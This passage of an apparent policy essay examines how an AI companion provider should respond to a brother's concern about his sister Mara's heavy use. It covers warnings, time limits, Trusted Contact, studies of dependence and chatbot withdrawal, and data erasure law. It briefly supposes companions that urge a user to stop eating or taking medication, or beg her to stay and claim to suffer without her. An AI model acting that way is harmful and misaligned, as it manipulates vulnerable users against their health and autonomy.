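The provider should use the mildest measure that could plausibly deal with the problem, and a message may not be enough. If Mara's companion is encouraging her to stop eating, the provider should change the companion's replies immediately and then ask her how she is.

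### Contact and offers of help

A private message is easy to send, but its wording affects whether Mara answers. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* and found that some safety measures had stigmatised the people they were meant to protect. Mara would probably respond better to "Somebody is worried about you. How are things?" than to "We have detected unhealthy use."

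Another weakness of warnings about overuse is that they depend on users choosing to stop once they know the risks. The people Eom and colleagues interviewed often recognised the risks and carried on. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field test in which users of ChatGPT and Claude saw on-screen warnings about the general risks of AI for about a week. The test did not establish that the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. A provider that responds to the brother by adding a banner to Mara's screen could easily prove in court that it had acted, but it would have little evidence that the banner helped.

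An offer of help should therefore include something Mara can do straight away, such as setting a limit, turning off notifications, cancelling the next renewal or finding a local therapist. She should be able to do any of these without first agreeing that she is addicted.

### Changing how the companion responds

The best evidence on changing a companion's behaviour comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted an open model's internal activations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

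Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and increased their desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points. The researchers detected no improvement in emotional or social health. Because they assigned the versions at random, the AI's behaviour caused these differences. In a survey, the differences might only reflect who had chosen a warm companion.

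Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimated that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, which is roughly what a companion app sells, they estimated one extra case for every 11.

A provider that makes its companion less clingy may lose fewer users than a short test would suggest. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

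However, a provider that slightly tones down an overly warm companion might make it easier to become attached to. In the trial, attachment was highest for the moderately warm version and lower for the warmest, which people found excessive. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most of the results, so the trial gives little support for wiping a companion's memory to reduce dependence.

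Everyone in the trial started with an unfamiliar AI, so nobody saw an existing companion turn cold. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and gave it up, grieving. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye at the end of the trial. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

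The provider should therefore stop the companion from pressuring Mara, such as by begging her to stay or claiming to suffer without her, but leave most of its ordinary friendliness alone. It should also tell her about the change so that she doesn't wonder what she did wrong.

### Time limits

A time limit suits someone who wants to keep her AI companion but stop spending five hours a day with it. ChatGPT may already suggest a break after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), but users can easily dismiss the suggestion.

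Mara could set the limit herself, with any increase taking effect the next day. A limit she set at noon would then still apply at two in the morning, when she finds it hardest to stop. If she lowered the daily limit by half an hour each week, it would fall from five hours to one in eight weeks. The limit should not end a conversation about self-harm, because a locked screen could leave her with nobody to direct her to help.

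A limit that the provider imposes is harder to justify. It takes away part of what she paid for, and hours are a poor measure of harm. She could also make up the time on another app, and the provider, which sees only its own usage figures, would think the limit had worked.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact is an optional ChatGPT feature that OpenAI began to introduce on 7 May 2026. It works in five steps:

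1. An adult user nominates one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in the ChatGPT settings.
2. The nominee receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern. If they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
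4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. It mentions that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, encourages the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

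The human review is the most important safeguard, since the user can't take back what an alert reveals. But a stranger may then read a very private conversation, and the alert may arrive an hour after the system first detected the danger. Fewer false alarms seem to justify these drawbacks, provided users know about them when they enrol.

The feature would do little for Mara's brother in the original case. It covers self-harm, so five hours a day and two weeks of missed work would not trigger an alert. It also sends information only one way, from OpenAI to the contact. A companion app could also let the contact raise concerns, and could take them more seriously than a stranger's because the user chose the contact.

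Consent given in advance avoids part of the conflict between Mara and her family. She chooses the contact while she is well and knows what that person will learn, so the provider doesn't have to decide which relative deserves to know. But on the night itself, Mara may no longer want her brother to hear anything, and letting her remove him as her contact at that moment would respect her wishes but defeat the purpose of the feature.

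Some people who most need a trusted contact will never enrol because they have nobody to name, which may be why they talk to an AI companion. Others hide their use from everyone, distrust their families or don't think they have a problem. Even a willing user has to send a friend an invitation that amounts to "I might talk to ChatGPT about harming myself", and many will put that off indefinitely.

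### Does using chatbots less help?

The brother assumes that his sister would be better off using the companion less. The best-known study of this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

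People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a five-point scale. These results don't prove that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but a bad month could still have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

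The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Its participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, under a tenth of Mara's five hours.

The assigned formats had small effects. Dependence was 0.07 points lower among people who used the neutral voice than among people who typed, and 0.11 points lower among those who used the more expressive voice. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted for time spent, and the voices themselves led people to spend more time.

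In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This is reassuring about brief use, but the trial did not test the effect of taking a chatbot away from someone who uses it five hours a day.

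A newer trial comes closer to the brother's request because it took AI away from people who already used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

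The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. A change of that size would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the break ended. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their mood and wider well-being did not detectably change.

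This is a real effect, but it may not apply to Mara. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Everyone had agreed to be paid to stop using ChatGPT, with $80 for two full weeks. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This could have distorted the result, although the researchers' checks gave similar estimates.

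Daily hours of AI use made no difference to how much the break helped, but people who had held their accounts longer benefited more. This is another reason for a provider not to rank users' need for help by their hours of use.

The longer-term evidence on people who use companions is only correlational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of that link. But the second survey measured later use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not take part again.

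None of these studies randomly assigned people to lose a companion they depended on and wanted to keep, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse such a trial. The evidence supports offering Mara a two-week break, but it does not show that forcing one on her would help.

### When a company takes a companion away

Companies have removed companions from large numbers of unwilling users several times. These events are the closest thing to evidence on forced closure.

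De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated Replika's removal of sexual roleplay in February 2023 as a natural experiment. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers compared posts from before and after the update, so they could rule out the explanation that distressed people had always used Replika. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, a fivefold increase but still only about one post in 150. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, negative posts stayed more frequent for close to a month. In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

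Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely later that year. Some users held digital funerals. A study summarised in *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users alternated between treating the loss as the end of a software product, a break-up and a death.

The same thing happened with a general assistant. According to the timeline in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user mourning a companion called Hugh: "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English posts from the first 48 hours after the August change. This gap suggests that no single figure can predict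 how users will react.

The largest withdrawal came in China in July 2026, when new rules on humanlike AI took effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen would disable user-created companions on 10 July and that users would lose their earlier conversations. ByteDance's Doubao set its own shutdown for 15 July but kept the data available until 15 October. Until then, users could move their characters to a sister app.

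Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes two Doubao users whose experiences bear on Mara's case. Li, a postgraduate student, had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Chen had modelled hers on an ex-boyfriend and become addicted to chatting with it, which made it harder to get over him. She still grieved when she lost it. She moved her data to the sister app, paid to build another version on a different platform, and would gladly have paid Doubao to bring the original back. Someone who sees her use as an addiction may be just as dependent after losing the companion.

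### What posts and interviews can show

Most of this evidence comes from forum posts and interviews, which can show the kinds of reaction a provider should expect, including ones no survey designer would have thought of, but not how common each reaction is. Someone who felt relieved when a companion disappeared has little reason to keep posting about it, and people who never joined the forum don't appear.

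Posts also reveal little about the people who wrote them. Namvarpour and colleagues had to infer from the text which posts came from teenagers, and in a test their classifier missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. Interviewers can ask people about their age and history, but Eom and colleagues recruited all 20 interviewees through online communities and acknowledge that such people are unusually reflective about their use.

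Reviews of this literature have the same weaknesses. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) found 14 studies of altered or lost companions, in which disruptions were linked to distress, depressive symptoms and feelings of isolation. Some users avoided all chatbots afterwards, while others tried to rebuild the companion elsewhere. The review searched only for open-access papers and describes the links as associations.

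Mara would also be in a different position from the users in these studies. When Replika changed, thousands of people lost the same thing on the same day and could comfort each other. If the provider closed only her account, she would face the loss alone and might know whom to blame.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* found that people who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. That is a reason to let Mara decide, although people who choose to leave may already have been more ready to go. Leaving by choice can still hurt. One married man uninstalled his app to protect his family and wrote that he felt "empty". *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who became sad or anxious when they tried to give up Character.AI.

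The same study of endings found that users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to repair their companion instead of accepting the loss. This counts against suspension, whose main attraction is that the provider can reverse it. Mara might spend the whole fortnight checking whether her companion was back. A fixed end date would reduce that problem, and repeated extensions would make it worse.

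### Gradual endings

Several researchers have proposed ways to make endings less abrupt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* presents prototypes, including a cloud-shaped companion with a life cycle that the user knows about from the start, and another that helps the user practise social skills for use with other people. For changes of model, *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends advance notice, a gradual rollout and a short period in which both versions are available. Chen Yu, a Fudan University researcher interviewed by Sixth Tone, wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters.

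A gradual ending for Mara might last eight weeks. She would choose the final date, save any conversations she wanted, and cut her daily use by half an hour each week. On the last day she could have a final conversation or skip it, and the provider would then close the account.

Endings programmed into a companion are harder to defend. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, expect users who have bonded with a companion might object vehemently if it were programmed to die. They point to Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, which died if children neglected them, causing real distress. Other Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest a happy departure like this might be easier to accept.

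But a happy departure is also a made-up story about software. A user who half believes her companion is alive could take the story as confirmation and start wondering where he went. Programmed endings would also take companions away from people who use them without trouble.

Moving slowly also has risks. If the companion is telling Mara to stop taking her medication, eight more weeks of it could do serious harm. Doubao's three months gave users time to adjust, but the company used that time to move them to another of its apps, where they might have ended up just as dependent.

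These designs are based mainly on complaints about sudden endings, and nobody appears to have tested in a trial whether a gradual ending hurts less. The complaints are still a sensible guide, and a provider risks little by letting a user who wants to leave choose between going today and going in eight weeks. A user who wants to stay is still forced to leave, even if the ending is gradual.

### New accounts and anger at the relative

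Even people who want to stop using AI find ways around a block. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 19% of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey had broken their promise, despite the browser extension and the $80. Mara would have neither if the provider closed her account. After the Chinese shutdowns, some people tried to revive their companions by uploading old chats to other apps, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

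Once Mara's account is closed, her original provider can no longer soften the companion's replies, set a limit or alert a contact, even if she moves to a less careful app. Closure is therefore a poor choice for a user the provider thinks is in danger, unless the companion itself is the danger and the provider can't fix it.

The brother also risks his relationship with Mara. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend, told the Associated Press that the Chinese shutdown felt like being "forced to be separated by our parents". Mara would have a more obvious person to blame in her brother. If she stopped speaking to him, she would lose both her companion and one of the few people still trying to reach her. He should normally tell her about his worries before he tells a company. She has much less reason to resent him if she chooses the limit or break herself.

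### Which measure for Mara

The provider should take a stronger measure only when it learns something new. A message from Mara that she has stopped sleeping is new information, but five more emails from the brother repeating the same complaint are not. Every restriction should lapse on its review date unless the provider has a current reason to renew it. Otherwise a short suspension could lengthen, as holds on brokerage accounts have.

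The table applies this to the different versions of Mara's case. The review dates are judgement calls, because no study has compared them. The worried brother and the controlling one get the same first response, since the provider usually can't tell them apart.

| Mara's situation | First measure | Review date | Her chance to reply | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother is worried, and nothing suggests immediate danger | A private message and an offer of help | 14 days | Before any restriction | Her own request, or specific evidence of serious harm |
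| She asks to leave | Closure once she confirms, with a slower ending if she wants one | The date she chooses | When she confirms | Nothing further is needed |
| She has tried to stop and failed | A limit that she sets, or a voluntary two-week break | Every 14 days | She can change the plan at each review | She asks for suspension or closure |
| She believes the companion is a living man | Replies that make clear it is software and never arrange a meeting | 3 days | In a conversation with a trained person | She plans to travel to meet him, or stops eating or taking medication |
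| She is 15, and her mother asks for closure | Suspension, once the mother has proved her authority and the link to the account | 7 days | Before closure, in a message of her own | Her mother still wants closure after the provider has heard from Mara, or the app bars under-18s |
| A guardian asks, and the court order covers the account | A time or spending limit, or suspension if her health is at immediate risk | 14 days | The provider and the guardian both ask what she wants | The limit fails, and the guardian shows good cause |
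| Her brother reports a threat of self-harm | A trained person reviews the account that evening and sends her crisis support | Within hours, and again the next day | Immediately, but urgent help does not wait for her answer | Signs of immediate danger justify calling the emergency services |
| Her brother is controlling her | The same private message, shown inside the app | 14 days | Before any restriction, where he is less likely to see it | Something Mara reports, or evidence that doesn't depend on him |

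## Deleting the data and keeping what is needed

Suppose Mara decides to leave, and the provider closes her account at the end of the fourth month. Closing the account does not erase her conversations from its servers, which amount to about 600 hours at five hours a day. Her right to have them erased depends mainly on where she lives. She may have reason to wait before using that right if anyone might later need to know what the companion wrote.

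### The European right to erasure

In the EU, the right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose formal name is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Britain has kept its own version. People can require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay on any of these grounds:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
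- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase it.
- The company collected it from a child through an online service.

Once an account has closed, the first ground is usually enough. A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and the provider of a companion app will probably say that it stores Mara's chats to perform its contract with her. That basis ends with the contract. The provider may have to keep a record of her $120 payment for tax, but tax law doesn't require it to keep 600 hours of chat.

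The provider also can't easily switch to a new legal basis for using Mara's data after she leaves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2019 that switching when the first basis ends is generally unfair. If the provider told Mara from the start that it also had a legitimate interest in training its models on her chats, she should object to that use in the same message.

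Mara's position is even stronger for messages about her health or sex life. The GDPR protects such data more strictly, so a contract alone does not justify using it. The provider would normally need her explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions to the right, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, some research, and bringing or defending legal claims. A provider that expects Mara to sue can therefore keep the relevant chats. The remote chance that any customer might sue should not be enough, because providers could then refuse any erasure request.

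According to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure*, a company has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If Mara asks on 1 March, she should have an answer by 1 April, or by 1 June at the latest. Secure Privacy adds that identity checks don't pause the deadline, but the EDPB's guidance on access requests allows a pause when a company has real doubts about who is asking and raises them promptly.

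Many organisations handle these requests badly. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 regulators examined how 764 organisations respond to them, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026) reports that many of the regulators were concerned that organisations had no internal procedure or an incomplete one. The exercise covered businesses of every kind, so AI companies may do better or worse.

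### California's deletion right

California's consumer privacy law gives residents a similar right with a different reach.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Personal data about the person, whoever supplied it | Personal data the business collected from the person |
| Reason needed | One of the six grounds | None |
| Time limit | One month, plus two if the request is complex | 45 days, plus 45 if the business needs longer |
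| Who must comply | Almost any organisation serving people in the EU | Larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in personal data |
| Exceptions most relevant to chats | Legal claims, legal obligations, free expression | The same, plus security, debugging and internal uses that customers would expect |

In California, Mara would not have to give a reason, but the law might not cover her provider. A business generally has to comply only if its yearly revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or it makes half its revenue from selling or sharing data. OpenAI easily qualifies, but some companion apps may be too small.

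The exception for internal uses is also vague. A provider could argue that customers expect it to use their chats to improve the product. Mara could reply that nobody who deletes romantic chats expects the company to keep studying them. Her reading seems better.

### Where one message can survive

One night Mara writes to her AI companion, "My brother drove me to the eating disorder clinic on Mill Street and told me I was pathetic." By morning, the provider may have stored that sentence in several places.

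The easiest copy to delete is the one in Mara's chat history. But the software may also have stored a separate memory, such as "Mara's brother is unkind to her", which can remain after the chat is deleted. A full deletion has to cover both. OpenAI provides separate controls for ChatGPT's memory, and archiving a chat removes it from the sidebar but not from OpenAI's systems.

Companies keep backup copies in case their main systems fail, and usually let them expire on a schedule, because editing one person out of every copy is slow and could damage the rest. Regulators in the EDPB exercise found recurring difficulties with backups, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). California's regulations allow a business to leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or uses it commercially. If the provider's backups last 90 days, Mara's sentence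 should disappear 90 days after the provider deletes it from the main system. The provider also needs a short list of deleted accounts, so that restoring a backup doesn't bring her chats back.

A third copy may be in a safety file. If an automated system flagged the message as a sign of danger, the provider may have saved an extract with a risk score and a reviewer's notes. A provider has a good reason to keep a record of a user it banned for threatening people, but much less reason to keep Mara's score after she leaves, unless the file shows what the provider knew about a danger to her.

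Personal data is harder to remove from training data. OpenAI's 30-day deletion excludes chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account, or must keep for security or legal reasons. Once a chat is separated from Mara's account, OpenAI may be unable to find her sentence when she asks. But removing her name leaves the clinic, the street and the brother in the text, and anyone who knows the family might recognise her. Under the GDPR, data that someone can still trace to a person remains personal data. According to TechGDPR, organisations that anonymised data instead of deleting it had mixed success.

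The last place is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Training on Mara's sentence changes many of them very slightly, and no single number contains the sentence, but models can still memorise text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training data. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in that data than something Mara typed once.

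The only sure way to remove her sentence's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to behave as though it had never seen certain data, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. The law is also unsettled. The EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each model individually. California amended its law that year to recognise that an AI system can contain personal information if it can output that information.

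Regulators have occasionally required a company to delete its models as well as its data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had allegedly kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. One user's request is very unlikely to get a model deleted. Mara's best protection is to switch off training before she writes anything private, since switching it off later generally affects only new chats.

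### What the companies promise

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the privacy policies and terms of six services that offer AI romance, three of them Chinese. The table lists five of the six alongside ChatGPT.

| Service | What it promises about deletion | Can the user refuse training? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Deletion within 30 days, with the exceptions above | Yes, in the settings |
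| Nomi | Immediate deletion, with no recovery | The policy offers no way |
| Replika | Set retention periods for different kinds of data, but no deadline for carrying out a deletion | The policy offers no way |
| Grok | Deletion requests join a queue | Yes, in the settings |
| Maoxiang | Deletion, except for logs that Chinese law requires | Yes, in the settings or by request |
| Zhumengdao | Deletion, except for logs that Chinese law requires | Only by request |

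Nomi makes the most attractive promise, but it would be hard to keep if the company makes ordinary backups. OpenAI's promise is less comforting but more informative. Zhan and colleagues studied only documents and did not test whether any company deletes the data it says it deletes.

Some providers' licences to use customers' content last longer than the account. Mara normally owns the copyright in what she writes, but the terms let the provider use it. Replika's terms require a licence that is "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable", so closing her account does not end it, and Replika can let others use her writing. Nomi's terms let it use customers' content when financing, selling or transferring the service.

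Zhan and colleagues argue that such licences defeat the purpose of the training opt-outs, but that seems too strong, at least in Europe, where permission to copy someone's writing does not override their rights over the personal data in it. A provider that has to erase Mara's chats can't use a copyright licence to keep them. The licence matters more for copies that the provider has stripped of her name, and for users in places with weak privacy laws.

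### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also suspend a company's deletion policy for everyone. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copies of their articles, and feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI said it stored the logs separately and limited access to a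 small legal and security team. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection to the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. A user who deleted a conversation about her marriage in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from her screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy because of the dispute over newspaper articles.

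The publishers also wanted older chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Almost none of the people who wrote those conversations had any connection with the case.

European users had a better argument against the retention order than Americans did. The GDPR lets a company refuse deletion to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law, so an American order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI would have needed another exception, most plausibly the one for legal claims. A provider should tell users that a court may delay deletion, and tell them again if one does.

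### Evidence that a family may need

Most legal holds begin without an order. In the United States, a company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and so must the person who plans to sue. If one side destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the side that destroyed it.

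Families who have an account deleted can lose evidence they later need to sue. Suppose Mara becomes seriously ill in the fourth month, and she and her brother ask the provider to delete all her data from the companion. The provider does so within 30 days. In the sixth month, her psychiatrist learns that the companion had told Mara to stop taking her medication. In California she would normally have two years to sue for an injury, but the provider has already deleted the best evidence of what the companion wrote.

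An export made before the deletion would preserve her conversations, but it would probably leave out the safety flags, the reviewers' notes and the version of the model that wrote each reply. Those records might show what the provider knew. The provider could also question whether anyone had edited her copy. The chat logs that Doe obtained through the court were valuable partly because they came from OpenAI.

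Under Article 18 of the EU's GDPR, Mara can ask the provider to restrict her data instead of deleting it, which means storing it and doing almost nothing else with it. She qualifies because the provider no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. The provider could then use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. It would have to tell her before lifting the restriction.

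In California, her lawyer can identify the account in a preservation letter and ask the provider to keep the chats and the safety records. The letter isn't a court order, but a provider that receives it will struggle to argue that it didn't expect a claim.

Restricted data might still be stolen or disclosed under a court order, and some people can't feel that they have left until their chats are gone. If Mara has capacity and no hold applies, she should be able to choose deletion even if her brother thinks she may regret it. The provider should tell her in one plain sentence that she may be deleting evidence. If her brother asks for the deletion, restriction is nearly always better, because it protects her whether he is right about the companion or trying to hide something.

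### What the brother can have deleted

Mara's sentence about the clinic also expresses an opinion about her brother. Under the GDPR, that opinion is his personal data, even though she wrote it and he has never seen it. Mara is exempt because the law does not apply to purely personal activities, but the company that stores her messages is not.

The brother can therefore make a request in his own right. He never signed a contract with the provider or consented to anything, so the provider probably relies on a legitimate interest in giving Mara the service she asked for. If he objects, the provider has to stop using the data about him unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh his interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

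Mara's brother has good reasons to want the sentence deleted. She may have described his drinking or divorce, or accused him of something he didn't do, and a company he has never dealt with may train a model on it. But the sentence is also part of her account of her own life. If he could have it removed, he could edit what she confides about him, and a controlling brother would gain the most from this.

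The provider can respect both interests by distinguishing between uses of the data. Mara should normally keep the sentence in her private history. Her brother should be able to stop the provider from training on passages about him, building a profile of him or showing the information to other users. If Mara later deletes her account, her copy is deleted too. Someone in Doe's position would have a stronger claim to erasure, because the user sent ChatGPT's reports about her to other people, though she would want to obtain the evidence before it was erased.

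To find the passages, someone would have to search Mara's chats for every mention of a brother, and giving him a detailed answer would reveal that she has an account. A provider that removes other people's details from all its training data, or doesn't train on companion chats, avoids most of this work.

In California, he would get much less. The deletion right covers only what a business collected from the person asking, and Mara supplied the sentence. It also excludes information a business maintains on behalf of someone else.

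He wrote the warning email himself, so he could ask the provider to erase it, but the provider could probably keep it while a claim remained possible. He would be unwise to ask, because the email is useful evidence.

### When a bankrupt company sells the chats

Character.AI's users face a different kind of deadline because the platform is being sold. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, at more than $32 million. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

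Adult users' chats would go to the buyer. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, and says it is transferring the information so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair point about active users, many of whom would be distressed to lose a companion, but it is a poor reason to transfer the chats of someone who stopped using the app two years ago.

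The company also says no under-18 account will move. That protects children only if the company knows their ages, and it may treat a 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth as an adult.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the coalition said there were more than 21 million American accounts. It objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

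The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November largely supports the complaint. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be moved without further consent, and that Character.AI's promises about privacy lapsed when the sale closed. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier template omitted all nine conditions the states wanted. Both documents predate the auction, so the final terms may be better.

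Under American bankruptcy law, a court must appoint a privacy ombudsman before approving a sale of personal information that would break the company's own privacy policy. The ombudsman gives independent advice on how the sale would affect customers. Character.AI argues that its policy permits the transfer, while the states cite the policy's promise not to sell personal information for money. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

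The contract for a bankruptcy sale can free the buyer from Character.AI's promises, but not from the GDPR or California's privacy law. Calli Schroeder, a privacy lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, therefore overstates the law when she describes bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". A buyer that runs the app in Europe will have to answer erasure requests there. An American in a state without a privacy law has much more to lose, because the company's promises may be her only protection.

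Users can still ask for a copy of their data and delete their accounts before the sale, as Bradbury (2026) advises in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*. Under the legal time limits, a European who asks on 5 December may have to wait until 5 January for an answer, and a Californian until 19 January, both after the planned closing date. Users should therefore ask the company to confirm that it will leave their chats out of the transfer even if it hasn't finished deleting them. Anyone who might sue should save the chats first and send a preservation letter.

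Customers can keep the ability to delete their data when a company is sold. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the bankruptcy court appointed an ombudsman, and by June of that year about 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted. The buyer, a nonprofit led by one of the company's founders, agreed to keep letting customers delete their data.

### A safe order of steps

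If Mara asks for closure and deletion on 1 March, the provider can finish within the European time limit and still give her a chance to change her mind about the chats.

1. **Verify, on 1 March.** The provider confirms through a private channel that the request is hers, or that the requester has legal authority. It asks whether she wants closure, deletion or both.
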